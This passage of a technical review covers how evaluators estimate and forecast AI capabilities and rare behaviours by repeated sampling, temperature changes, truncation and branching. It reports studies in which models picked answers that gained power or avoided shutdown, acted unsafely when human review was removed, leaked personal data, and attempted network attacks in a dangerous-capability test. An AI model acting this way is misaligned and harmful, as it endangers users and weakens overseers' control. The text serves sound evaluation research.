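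They also change how the evaluator spends the budget. A task with a success rate of 25% and one with 75% are both practically certain to fall within 100 attempts, so measuring either more precisely tells the evaluator almost nothing about pass@100. Their rule always gives the next run to the task with the fewest successes so far, and among equals to the one with the fewest attempts. In an idealised case where the evaluator already knows every success rate, they show that the best number of runs for a task is proportional to

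√(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)).

This expression is largest at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.5% for a forecast of pass@100. It falls towards zero for much easier tasks and for tasks so hard that k attempts will hardly ever solve them.

The practical rule differs from the ideal one on tasks the model can't do. It never moves on from a task until the model succeeds, and Kazdan and colleagues' justification assumes every success rate is above zero. On a benchmark with many impossible tasks, the rule would use nearly all the runs on them. In simulations, it clearly beat an even spread of runs on sets with one very hard task among easy ones, and did about as well or better elsewhere. On their real data, the researchers found it hard to separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the better fit.

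For the main test, they used existing data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, from three datasets of 100 to 200 problems each. They forecast success rates for up to 1,000 attempts, using budgets that averaged between 1 and 100 attempts per problem, and compared the forecasts with the success rates in the full data. The combined method came closest to the true curve across the models and datasets. The regression did worst and often forecast pass rates above 100%. This is partly because the version they tested, as they write it, fits a line to the logarithm of pass@k itself. The 2024 power law describes the negative logarithm of pass@k and can't produce an impossible rate.

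### What the counts leave undetermined

A forecasting method that worked well on three datasets may still fail on the next one. Suppose an evaluator runs each of many tasks once and the model solves half of them. Pass@2 would be 75% if every task has a 50% success rate, but only 50% if the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. The evaluator could tell these cases apart by running each task a second time, but not by adding more tasks with one run each.

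Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the same difficulty arises for any number of runs per task. With n runs per task, the distribution of success counts determines only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, while pass@k depends on the averages up to p^k. When k is larger than n, different mixtures of easy and hard tasks can therefore produce the same distribution of counts but different values of pass@k, however many tasks the evaluator adds. For some special mixtures, the counts do determine pass@k. In one example, two mixtures give the same distribution of counts at 64 runs per task, but the unsolved share falls as a power law in one and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

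To find out how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used the 2024 data, which had 10,000 attempts per problem, to work out what an evaluator with far fewer runs could have known. Llama-3-70B left 3.1% of the competition mathematics problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 16 runs per task, the counts would have been compatible with an unsolved share anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of more than 2,600. With 64 runs per task, the range shrank to 3.1–3.2%. On programming contest problems, the range at 16 runs was proportionally much narrower, from 50% to 78%.

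These ranges are optimistic because they assume enough tasks to eliminate sampling error in the counts, whereas real benchmarks have about a hundred. Singh and Singh also give a more cautious interval that allows for sampling error. For Llama-3-8B on the mathematics problems at 16 runs, that interval typically extended from almost zero to 42%.

They tested the beta-binomial forecast in the same way, by fitting it to the counts that 64 runs per task would produce:

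| Tasks and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts, estimate from full data | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| School arithmetic, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-70B | 68% | 72% |

In three of the four cases the forecast made the model look somewhat less capable than it was. On school arithmetic it was wrong by a factor of about 200 in the other direction. That set contains one task with a success rate of 0.13%, while the model solves every other task more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve that fits the 126 easier tasks leaves almost no room for such an outlier. (The fit used the same number of runs for each task, so the example doesn't test Kazdan and colleagues' sampling rule.)

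The beta distribution also assumes that every task has some chance of success, so the forecast approaches 100% as k grows. In the programming set, 87 of the 140 tasks had no success in 10,000 attempts. Some of them may be very hard and others impossible for the model, but the fitted curve implies that all of them would eventually be solved. An evaluator who used it to forecast the results of millions of attempts could credit a model with abilities it doesn't have.

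Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates, for k up to n, separately from extrapolations to larger k. For larger k, they recommend reporting the range of values that the data allow. Any forecast from a fitted curve should also state its assumptions and how well the curve predicted data that weren't used to fit it.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

In deployment, users also send different prompts, and a model that behaves well on a thousand of them may behave badly on one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such cases before anyone observes them.

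They start from the elicitation probability of a prompt, which is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. It is the success rate p again, with the prompt in the place of the task. If deployment brings n prompts with elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n and the model answers each once, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

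This reduces to the pass@k formula when all the probabilities are equal. The overall risk can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to succeed. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

A yes-or-no test of 1,000 prompts might show no bad answers at all. The elicitation probabilities contain more information, because some prompts will have come closer than others. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

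score = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should be close to a straight line in this upper tail. The researchers fit the line to the ten scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the line rises by half a point for each tenfold increase in rarity:

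| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

Only the first two rows lie within the evaluation. The others are forecasts, which the developer could take as a warning that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will probably include one that produces the behaviour about a fifth of the time.

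On harmful requests, the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

In a different experiment, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts with instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how likely the model was, under each prompt, to pick the multiple-choice answer that gave it more power or kept it from being switched off. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. A developer most needs a forecast when no prompt in the evaluation has pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18. The researchers point out that answers to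 multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended situations.

The largest forecasts checked against real data covered fewer than a million prompts, so forecasts for billions remain untested. The method also takes a lot of compute for agents. An evaluator can calculate the probability of a fixed answer directly from the model, but can only estimate the probability of success on a long task by running the task many times.

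### Behaviour that no sample contains

The forecast works only if the rare cases continue the pattern of the common ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when they don't, and splits the error of Jones and colleagues' forecast into three main parts.

Part of the forecast's error is noise, because the ten highest scores vary from one evaluation to the next. With ten scores and the usual way of assigning ranks, this noise makes the forecast too high on average, which exaggerates the danger. Another part comes from curvature. If the scores in the tail don't lie on a straight line, the extended line will be too high or too low, depending on which way they bend.

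The remaining part arises when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set happens to lack. The line then describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum built a simple example in which an agent navigates small grid mazes. About 0.15% of the mazes contain many traps and the rest have none. An evaluation with 96 mazes has no trapped maze about 87% of the time, while a deployment with 1,920 mazes contains about three. The agent's performance on trap-free mazes doesn't show how badly it will do among the traps, so fitting a better curve to the same data wouldn't help.

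The forecasts also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user messages that a public dataset marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60. A curved tail can produce the same shortfall as kinds of prompt missing from the sample, so these results don't show how much of the error came from the missing kinds.

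Repeated runs of a single task have the same weakness. Suppose a model uses a strategy that always works in 1 run out of 10,000, and every other strategy fails. An evaluator who makes 1,000 runs will see 1,000 failures about 90% of the time. A model without the capability would also fail every run, so the evaluator cannot distinguish the two models by fitting a curve to those failures. Yet in 50,000 runs, the first model would succeed at least once with a probability of more than 99%.

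Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its rare failures follow the line that the forecast assumes. In the maze experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14. But the training needs examples of the rare failures, so it can't help with kinds that nobody has thought of, and it changes the model that the evaluator set out to measure. Evaluators can also sample the inputs they suspect, though Schwarzer and Niekum caution that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test. If the evaluator in the example didn't know which inputs to suspect, they would need about 30,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing the working strategy at least once.

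## Which changes to sampling bring out different behaviour?

An evaluator whose runs have all failed can repeat them under the same conditions or change conditions such as the temperature, the truncation rule, the first token of the answer, the wording of the prompt or the version of the model. Each of these changes can reveal behaviour that the others miss, and some can also hide it. Evaluators can also add weight noise (small random changes to a model's parameters), but this is mainly of interest when a model may be withholding a capability.

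### What temperature does to an unlikely token

Under the softmax formula, two tokens with scores z_a and z_b have probabilities in the ratio exp((z_a − z_b) / T), where T is the temperature. A token that is 99 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is therefore 99^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T.

Suppose a task begins with a choice between two tokens. At temperature 1, the model picks the usual token, which leads nowhere, 99% of the time and the useful token 1% of the time, a ratio of 99 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the ratio becomes 99², or 9,801, to 1, and the useful token's chance falls to about 0.01%. At temperature 2, the ratio becomes the square root of 99, or about 10, to 1, and the chance rises to about 9%.

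The temperature also applies to every later token. Suppose the model must write 200 more tokens after the useful one, and at temperature 1 each carries a 0.1% chance of a slip that ruins the run. The results are:

| Temperature | Useful token | No slip in 200 tokens | Success rate | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | nearly 100% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 82% | 0.8% | 56% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 53% | 1.1% | 68% |
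| 1.5 | 4.5% | 14% | 0.6% | 46% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 2% |

An evaluator who ran this task 100 times at temperature 0.5 or 2 would almost certainly miss the capability. The best temperature is lower for longer tasks. It drops from about 1.2 when the model has to write 200 tokens to about 0.85 when it has to write 2,000, because the model has more chances to make a mistake.

Real tasks mostly show the same single peak. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models of up to 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. On some, the model was always right at temperature 0 and got worse as the temperature rose. On others, it was always wrong at 0, improved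 up to some temperature and then declined.

### When truncation makes a behaviour impossible

In the example at temperature 1, the usual token has a probability of 99%, so top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps that token and removes the useful one. The chance of success is then exactly zero, and so is pass@k for every k. After 10,000 failures the evaluator could put an upper bound of 0.03% on the success rate, but only for the truncated policy. A user who switches truncation off would succeed about once in 120 runs. Top-k sampling likewise removes any token that ranks below the k most probable ones.

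If the software applies the temperature first, as is common, the temperature affects which tokens truncation removes. Any temperature above about 1.56 brings the usual token's probability below 95%, so the useful token can be sampled again. At low temperatures, truncation removes more options. At temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, an option in a two-way choice needs a probability of at least about 15% at temperature 1 to avoid removal.

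Truncation can also help, because it removes the slips that make high temperatures unusable. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model nearly always produced nonsense above temperature 1.5, but that with min-p sampling they could go up to 4. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, in their case one tenth. In the worked example at temperature 2, this rule would barely keep the useful token and would remove every slip, raising the success rate from 0.02% to 9%. At temperature 1, the same rule would remove the useful token.

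An evaluator measuring capability should also test without truncation, at least if users can turn it off.

### Many temperatures or one?

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, argue that no single temperature shows everything a model can do. They tested four Qwen3 models on two years of the AIME (a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year), on the MATH500 problem set, on programming and on questions about characters' beliefs. For each problem they drew 1,024 answers at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. They then compared the share of problems solved at temperature 0.6 with the share solved at any temperature:

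| Model | Five benchmarks, temperature 0.6 | Five benchmarks, all temperatures | AIME 2025, temperature 0.6 | AIME 2025, all temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.2% | 76.1% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.8% | 57.2% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.7% | 54.9% | 20.0% | 36.7% |

The average gain is 7.3 points, but the second figure in each pair comes from about twelve times as many answers as the first. To check whether the extra answers explained the gain, Wu and colleagues sampled Qwen3-4B 13,312 times per problem at temperature 0.7 on AIME 2025. The answers after the first 1,024 solved no further problems, whereas sampling at all the temperatures solved two more. Some of the extra answers had correct final results, but GPT-5, which the researchers used as a judge, rejected their reasoning.

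This is useful evidence, but it comes from one model and a set with only ten or so unsolved problems. Even after 13,312 failures, the true success rate could be 0.02%. Some of the differences between temperatures may also be due to chance. On one problem, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. Wu and colleagues present this as a problem that only some temperatures can solve. But if the success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would still produce no successes about 14% of the time.

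In the same data, the share of correct answers was almost identical at every temperature, because easy problems dominate the average. An evaluator who compared only average scores would miss any differences between temperatures and conclude that temperature doesn't matter.

Orly and colleagues asked why most people still use a single temperature if mixing them helps. They calculated the best way to divide k attempts among temperatures and compared it with other strategies using the same number of attempts. The best division beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. But when they chose the single temperature to suit k, most of that advantage disappeared. An even spread over all temperatures did slightly worse than a well-chosen single one.

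Their explanation is that a compromise temperature is usually good enough. Suppose two tasks each have a 1% success rate at their own best temperature and a 0% success rate at the other's. If 100 attempts per task are split equally between the two temperatures, each task gets 50 attempts at its best temperature and a 39% chance of at least one success. If a temperature in between gives a 0.7% success rate on both tasks, 100 attempts per task at that temperature raise the chance to 50%. Splitting the attempts is better only if the success rate at the compromise temperature is less than about half the best rate, and most tasks' useful temperature ranges overlap too much for that. The useful range shrinks as tasks get harder, but slowly.

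The best single temperature depends on the number of attempts, k, because k determines which tasks the choice of temperature can affect. With 100 attempts, a model will almost certainly solve a task it gets right half the time at almost any temperature, and will almost certainly fail one it gets right once in a million attempts at any temperature. The choice only matters for tasks that need very roughly 100 attempts, so the evaluator should pick a temperature that suits those.

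The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measured gains against different baselines. Wu and colleagues' baseline was a default temperature with far fewer attempts, while Orly and colleagues' was a tuned temperature with equal attempts. The smaller gain, found by Orly and colleagues, is the better guide for an evaluator with a fixed budget and a large benchmark.

Tuning the temperature is harder when a dangerous-capability evaluation has a single task that the model has never solved, because the failures don't show which temperature is better. The evaluator could tune on easier tasks of the same kind. Orly and colleagues found that tuning on even a badly distorted mix of difficulties lowered performance by less than 10% in about nine cases out of ten. But they only reweighted the same questions, so this doesn't show that a temperature tuned on school mathematics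 would work for a network attack.

Spreading the attempts across temperatures then protects against choosing the wrong one. Suppose that one of four temperatures gives a 5% success rate and the others give none. With 25 attempts at each, the evaluator has a 72% chance of at least one success. Putting all 100 attempts at one temperature gives a 99.4% chance if it is the right one and no chance otherwise, so an evaluator who picks at random has about a 25% chance overall.

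### Do harder problems need higher temperatures?

Slocum and colleagues found that they do, up to a point. Their model had gone through preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that raters prefer. They drew 128 answers per problem at three temperatures. On the hardest school arithmetic problems, the share solved was:

| Attempts | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.1 | Temperature 1.2 |
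|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 16 | 16.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 21.7% |

Temperature 1 was best with few attempts, but temperature 1.1 was five points ahead with 128. Temperature 1.2 was far behind at every number of attempts. On problems of medium difficulty, temperature 1 was still best at 128 attempts, with 85% against 80% at temperature 1.1.

A problem is hard when the model's most likely approaches fail, so shifting probability to less likely ones, as a higher temperature does, tends to help until the text starts to break down. For any one problem, the temperature with the highest success rate is best at every number of attempts, k, but the best temperature across a set of problems can change as k increases. With 128 attempts, a slightly lower success rate makes little difference on problems where the rate was high, while the hardest problems gain from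 any increase.

The pattern is only a tendency. Slocum and colleagues' most direct evidence is a trend of best temperature against difficulty, but that temperature is a setting they built into the model's training that flattens the distribution over whole answers, not the ordinary sampling temperature. Wu and colleagues found no consistent link between higher temperatures and better reasoning. An evaluator who has only failures should probably try a somewhat higher temperature first, but the jump from 1.1 to 1.2 in the table shows that even a small increase can make results worse.

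### Forcing the first token and rewording the prompt

Raising the temperature adds randomness at every token, though only one choice may need to change. First-token branching, introduced by Wang and Zhou in 2024, varies only the first token. It forces each of the most probable first tokens in turn, then decodes greedily. In the worked example, it would find the solution on the second branch, because greedy decoding makes no mistakes after the first token. Sampling at the best temperature would need about 265 runs for a 95% chance of one success.

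A success found this way shows that the model can finish the task from that token, but not how often a user would see that success. To estimate that, the evaluator has to multiply the branch's success rate by the probability of the forced token. In the example, the forced branch always succeeds, but ordinary sampling at temperature 1 succeeds in only 0.8% of runs. The method also requires an interface that lets the evaluator write the start of the answer. Current models often reason at length before they answer, so the first token probably affects the outcome less than it did in 2024, and evaluators may learn more by branching later in a run.

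Rewording the prompt changes the model's token scores, so it can make an unlikely token the most probable one. Raising the temperature brings the tokens' probabilities closer together but doesn't change their order.

Suppose an evaluator has ten reasonable wordings for a task. One gives a 20% success rate and the others give none. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and runs it 100 times has a 10% chance of seeing a success. Running each wording ten times raises that to 89%. If all ten wordings were equally good, spreading the runs would not lower the chance of a success, so there is little reason to run many attempts with a single prompt. The report should give results for each wording, because the pooled rate of 2% would not match the success rate of any of them.

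Some wordings help only because they get the model to answer in a format the grader accepts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from brief reinforcement learning on mathematics to better formatting, with a smaller gain in reasoning after longer training. Clear formatting instructions may therefore recover part of what looks like missing ability.

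### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can reach?

Developers make most reasoning models by training a base model with reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this training adds abilities or only makes the model use existing ones more often.

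Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions were better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one experiment they followed Qwen2.5-7B through its training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

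| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base version of this model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training adds no new approaches. They think it makes some of the base model's existing approaches more likely, while others that would have solved a few more problems become too rare to appear. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, the gap narrowed only slightly.

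The narrowing was small early in training. After 150 steps, three of the six training algorithms gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the same problems. Both models were sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which probably removes more options from the trained model because its probabilities are more concentrated. This may account for part of the gap.

Preference training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Slocum and colleagues calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the original model was equally likely to give, training with a typical setting would in theory raise the preferred answer's probability to 99.9999%. The other answer would then appear about once in a million samples.

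Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the correct answers a base model reaches only after many attempts rest on faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if a judge model also accepted the reasoning. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. The result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model whose reliability they checked by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard school arithmetic problems that the base model solved. On AIME 2024, they could check only a handful of problems. Faulty reasoning therefore can't explain every base-model success, though it may explain the crossover on the hardest mathematics.

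Wu and colleagues' results fall between these positions. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B never quite matched a version that had received further reinforcement learning. With all temperatures combined, each model failed on three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, though not the same three. The original model probably had about fourteen times as many attempts in that comparison.

Later experiments support parts of both views. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model failed under greedy decoding before training but solved afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 samples per problem, so training had made existing solutions more frequent. But *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training solved a fair number of problems that the base model had failed 256 times,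 although as training went on, the model failed more and more problems that it could solve before.

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its success rate on a problem is 0.2%, all 256 attempts will fail about 60% of the time, so the base model would probably have solved some of these problems in a second round of sampling. It is harder to explain away a further experiment in the same study, in which training only on groups of eight attempts that had all failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept rising.

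Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some common in its data and others rare, and then continued with reinforcement learning. More training on the common digits reduced the share of images the network could get right within several attempts. Training on the rare digits raised that share at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. They suggest that language models behave similarly. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, a model has little to forget, so gains appear at large k, but in mathematics forgetting can outweigh the gains. The digit network is very different from a language model, but this account fits both the early rise in *Ring-Zero* and the later decline in the table above.

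### Which version should an evaluator test?

If people can use only the released model, the evaluator should test that version. The base model's pass@256 would overstate what users can do, and its pass@1 would understate it. On Yue and colleagues' competition problems, the base model's pass@1 was 10%, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 28%.

An attacker who can download or steal the weights of both the base model and the trained version can use either. The trained version is better for anyone who can make only a few attempts, which probably includes most people attempting a long network attack. For short tasks that a program can check, an attacker could make thousands of attempts, and the base model might then succeed where the trained version doesn't. An evaluator with access to both should divide the attempts between them and report the results separately. A base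 model may need a carefully written prompt before it follows instructions, so its failures in a long agent task are weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

Later versions of a model can also exceed the base model's pass@k. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one solved more problems than its base model at every k they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that small amounts of help from a teacher, on problems just out of reach, also extended the range of problems a model could solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which otherwise agrees with Yue and colleagues, accepts that outside material of this kind can have that effect. A developer who continues training in this way therefore needs to test the new version, because it may solve problems that the base model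 failed, however many attempts the base model was given.

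## How can evaluators explore from states a model has already reached?

Suppose a task has five consecutive steps, and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. A full run succeeds about once in 3,125 attempts, and only one run in 625 reaches the last step. An evaluator who makes 1,000 full runs will probably see the model try the last step once or twice, which is too few attempts to learn much from. Most of the compute goes into repeating the early steps.

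An evaluator who can save the state after each successful step and continue from there needs about five tries per step, or about 25 partial runs in total. These partial runs show that the model can do the task, but they don't directly show how often a full run would succeed.

### Go-Explore

The idea comes from research on video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards, and learning agents did badly at it. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) attributed this to how the agents explored. To return to a promising place, an agent usually repeated its earlier behaviour with some random actions mixed in, and those actions often stopped it from getting there. If a place takes 200 precise moves to reach and any random move ruins the attempt, an agent that moves randomly 1% of the time gets there in 13% of tries. At 5%, it gets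 there about once in 29,000 tries. Agents also lost track of promising places once their training had moved on to other parts of the game.

Go-Explore separates returning from exploring:

1. Keep an archive of situations in the game, which at first contains only the start.
2. Pick one from the archive, with a preference for those that have had few visits or have recently led somewhere new.
3. Return to it without any random actions, most simply by restoring a saved copy of the game.
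4. Take random actions from there (100 of them in the Atari games).
5. Add each new kind of situation to the archive, along with the moves that lead to it. If the situation is already there, keep whichever path is better. Then go back to step 2.

In their 2021 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues tested this on eleven Atari games that were hard for earlier algorithms. A saved path works only if the game responds in exactly the same way each time, so they then trained a policy to imitate the best paths in a version of each game with added randomness. The average scores on four of the games were:

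| Game | Average human | Best earlier algorithm | Best path found | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |

The trained policy beat the average human on all eleven games. It also beat the best earlier algorithm on all but one, where both reached the maximum score. When a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf, a standard learning algorithm never earned a reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves.

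The method explores by taking random actions, so a path it finds shows that the game has a solution, but not that any particular agent could find it. To learn about a model, the evaluator has to let the model choose the actions after each return instead. This is also likely to work better. When Ecoffet and colleagues explored with the policy they were training, it eventually discovered more than four times as many new situations as random actions did.

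Later versions use a language model for more of the work. In Intelligent Go-Explore, a language model picks the most promising state from the archive, and a language-model agent acts from that state. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025), which compares this method with related ones, argues that "promising" is ill-defined here.

### Branching where the model is uncertain

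It is easy to return to an earlier point in a text, since the evaluator only has to give the model the same opening tokens again. It is harder to decide which of several thousand tokens to return to. Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, choose the points where the model is least certain about the next token. They measure uncertainty by the entropy,

H = −(the sum of p_v × log p_v over all tokens v),

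where p_v is the probability of token v. With two equally likely tokens, H is 0.69. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, it is 0.06.

The model first writes a complete answer. The algorithm finds the tokens with the highest entropy, cuts the answer at those points and has the model continue several times from each cut. It estimates the value of each cut point as the share of continuations from there that reach the correct answer.

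Zheng and colleagues built this branching method for training. The values adjust how strongly each continuation changes the model, giving less weight where the chance of success has risen since the previous cut and more where it has fallen. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B scored 40.2% after this training and 34.1% after a standard method that uses only full runs. The general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.2% with the new method and 22.7% with the standard one, and a version specialised in mathematics scored 39.1% with both. The two methods used different amounts of compute, so more sampling may explain part of the gains. The scores also describe models after training, so they aren't evidence that branching reveals more of a fixed model's abilities than full runs do.

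An evaluator could still use the values to find where a run goes wrong. If continuations succeed 50% of the time from the first cut, 48% from the second and 3% from the third, the mistake lies between the second and third cuts.

However, entropy can be a poor guide to hidden capabilities. In the earlier example where the useful token had a 1% chance and the usual one 99%, the entropy at the fork is only 0.06, so this method would probably branch somewhere else. Forcing unlikely tokens, as Wang and Zhou did, would find the useful token. Zheng and colleagues also discard any problem on which all the initial attempts fail, because it gives no signal for training, but these problems matter most to an evaluator looking for hidden capabilities.

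### Branching within a conversation

Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) built DIVERT, the method in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, for evaluation. They tested customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with a language model playing the customer.

DIVERT begins with a few full conversations per task. Before each customer message, it saves a snapshot of the conversation, the agent's internal notes, the simulated customer, the company's database and the random seed. A language model then reads a finished conversation and picks the customer message where a different reply would change the agent's behaviour most. It writes three alternative replies that should keep the customer's goal, and DIVERT selects the one least similar in meaning to the original. The conversation resumes from the snapshot with the new reply, and the result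 joins the pool that later branches can start from.

In one airline task, the agent had no proof that a customer had insurance and rightly didn't cancel the booking. In the branch, the customer gave an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled it even though the company's records showed no insurance.

Nakash and colleagues compared versions of the method with a fixed budget of twelve conversations per task. The agent was GPT-OSS-120B, and the figures are averages over the three companies, which had 278 tasks between them:

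| Twelve conversations per task | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full, 4 branches with an ordinary next reply | 15.1 | 75 |
| 8 full, 4 branches with a rewritten reply | 15.8 | 80 |
| 8 full, 4 branches with the least similar of three rewritten replies | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching alone found failures in fewer tasks than full conversations did. Branches from the same conversation share its early part, so they cover fewer possibilities than new conversations do. Coverage improved only when the customer also said something different.

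Branching saved a modest number of tokens. On the airline tasks, a branch used about 3,270 agent tokens, compared with about 4,070 for a full conversation. Choosing the junction and writing the replies took another 430 tokens, which a cheaper model could produce if the agent under test were expensive. Branching should save more on tasks with a long, routine beginning.

The failure counts should be interpreted with caution. The branches contain harder customers than the full conversations do, because the instructions for the rewritten replies ask for a message that challenges the agent. In a check on the airline tasks, a language-model judge classified 25% of the rewritten messages as not pursuing the task's goal, compared with 28% of the originals. Rewriting therefore didn't make the customers go off task more often, but simulated customers may have caused some of the failures in both groups.

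### Giving every model the same beginning

The evaluator can also write or collect the beginning in advance. For *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) took 157 records of agents using tools and cut each one where a risk first appeared. In 54 cases they made another cut just before the risky action. They then varied one feature at a time, such as how many people the action would affect or whether anyone would review it. In one record, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight while a video editor is running, and the altered version replaces the video editor with an intensive-care monitor. Twenty models continued 1,249 such beginnings with one thought and one action each, and three language models judged whether the action was safe.

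Frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases when there was no safe way to carry out the request, and in 5–7% when there was. When human review was removed, models acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases in which they had acted safely on the original record. In one of these scenarios, models that had withheld customers' personal data sent it to an outsider once the user had authorised the transfer in advance and could no longer be reached. Some people would call that following instructions. On a sample of 84 actions, a larger panel of judges agreed with human safety labels 79% of the time.

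With a fixed beginning, all models face the same decision, so a model can't look safe just because it never reached that decision. But it may look more dangerous than it is if it would have stopped earlier to ask a question. It may also behave differently when it continues a record it didn't write. Shang and colleagues point out that their test measures the next decision, not how errors build up over a full run.

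Evaluators have to decide how much of the task to complete before the model starts. Claude Mythos Preview first failed AISI's "Cooling Tower" attack in the ordinary office network, so AISI couldn't observe whether it could attack the industrial controls. Starting the model inside the industrial part would have tested that skill. A success from there would show that the model can attack industrial controls once someone has got it through the office network.

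### Searching for the worst starting point

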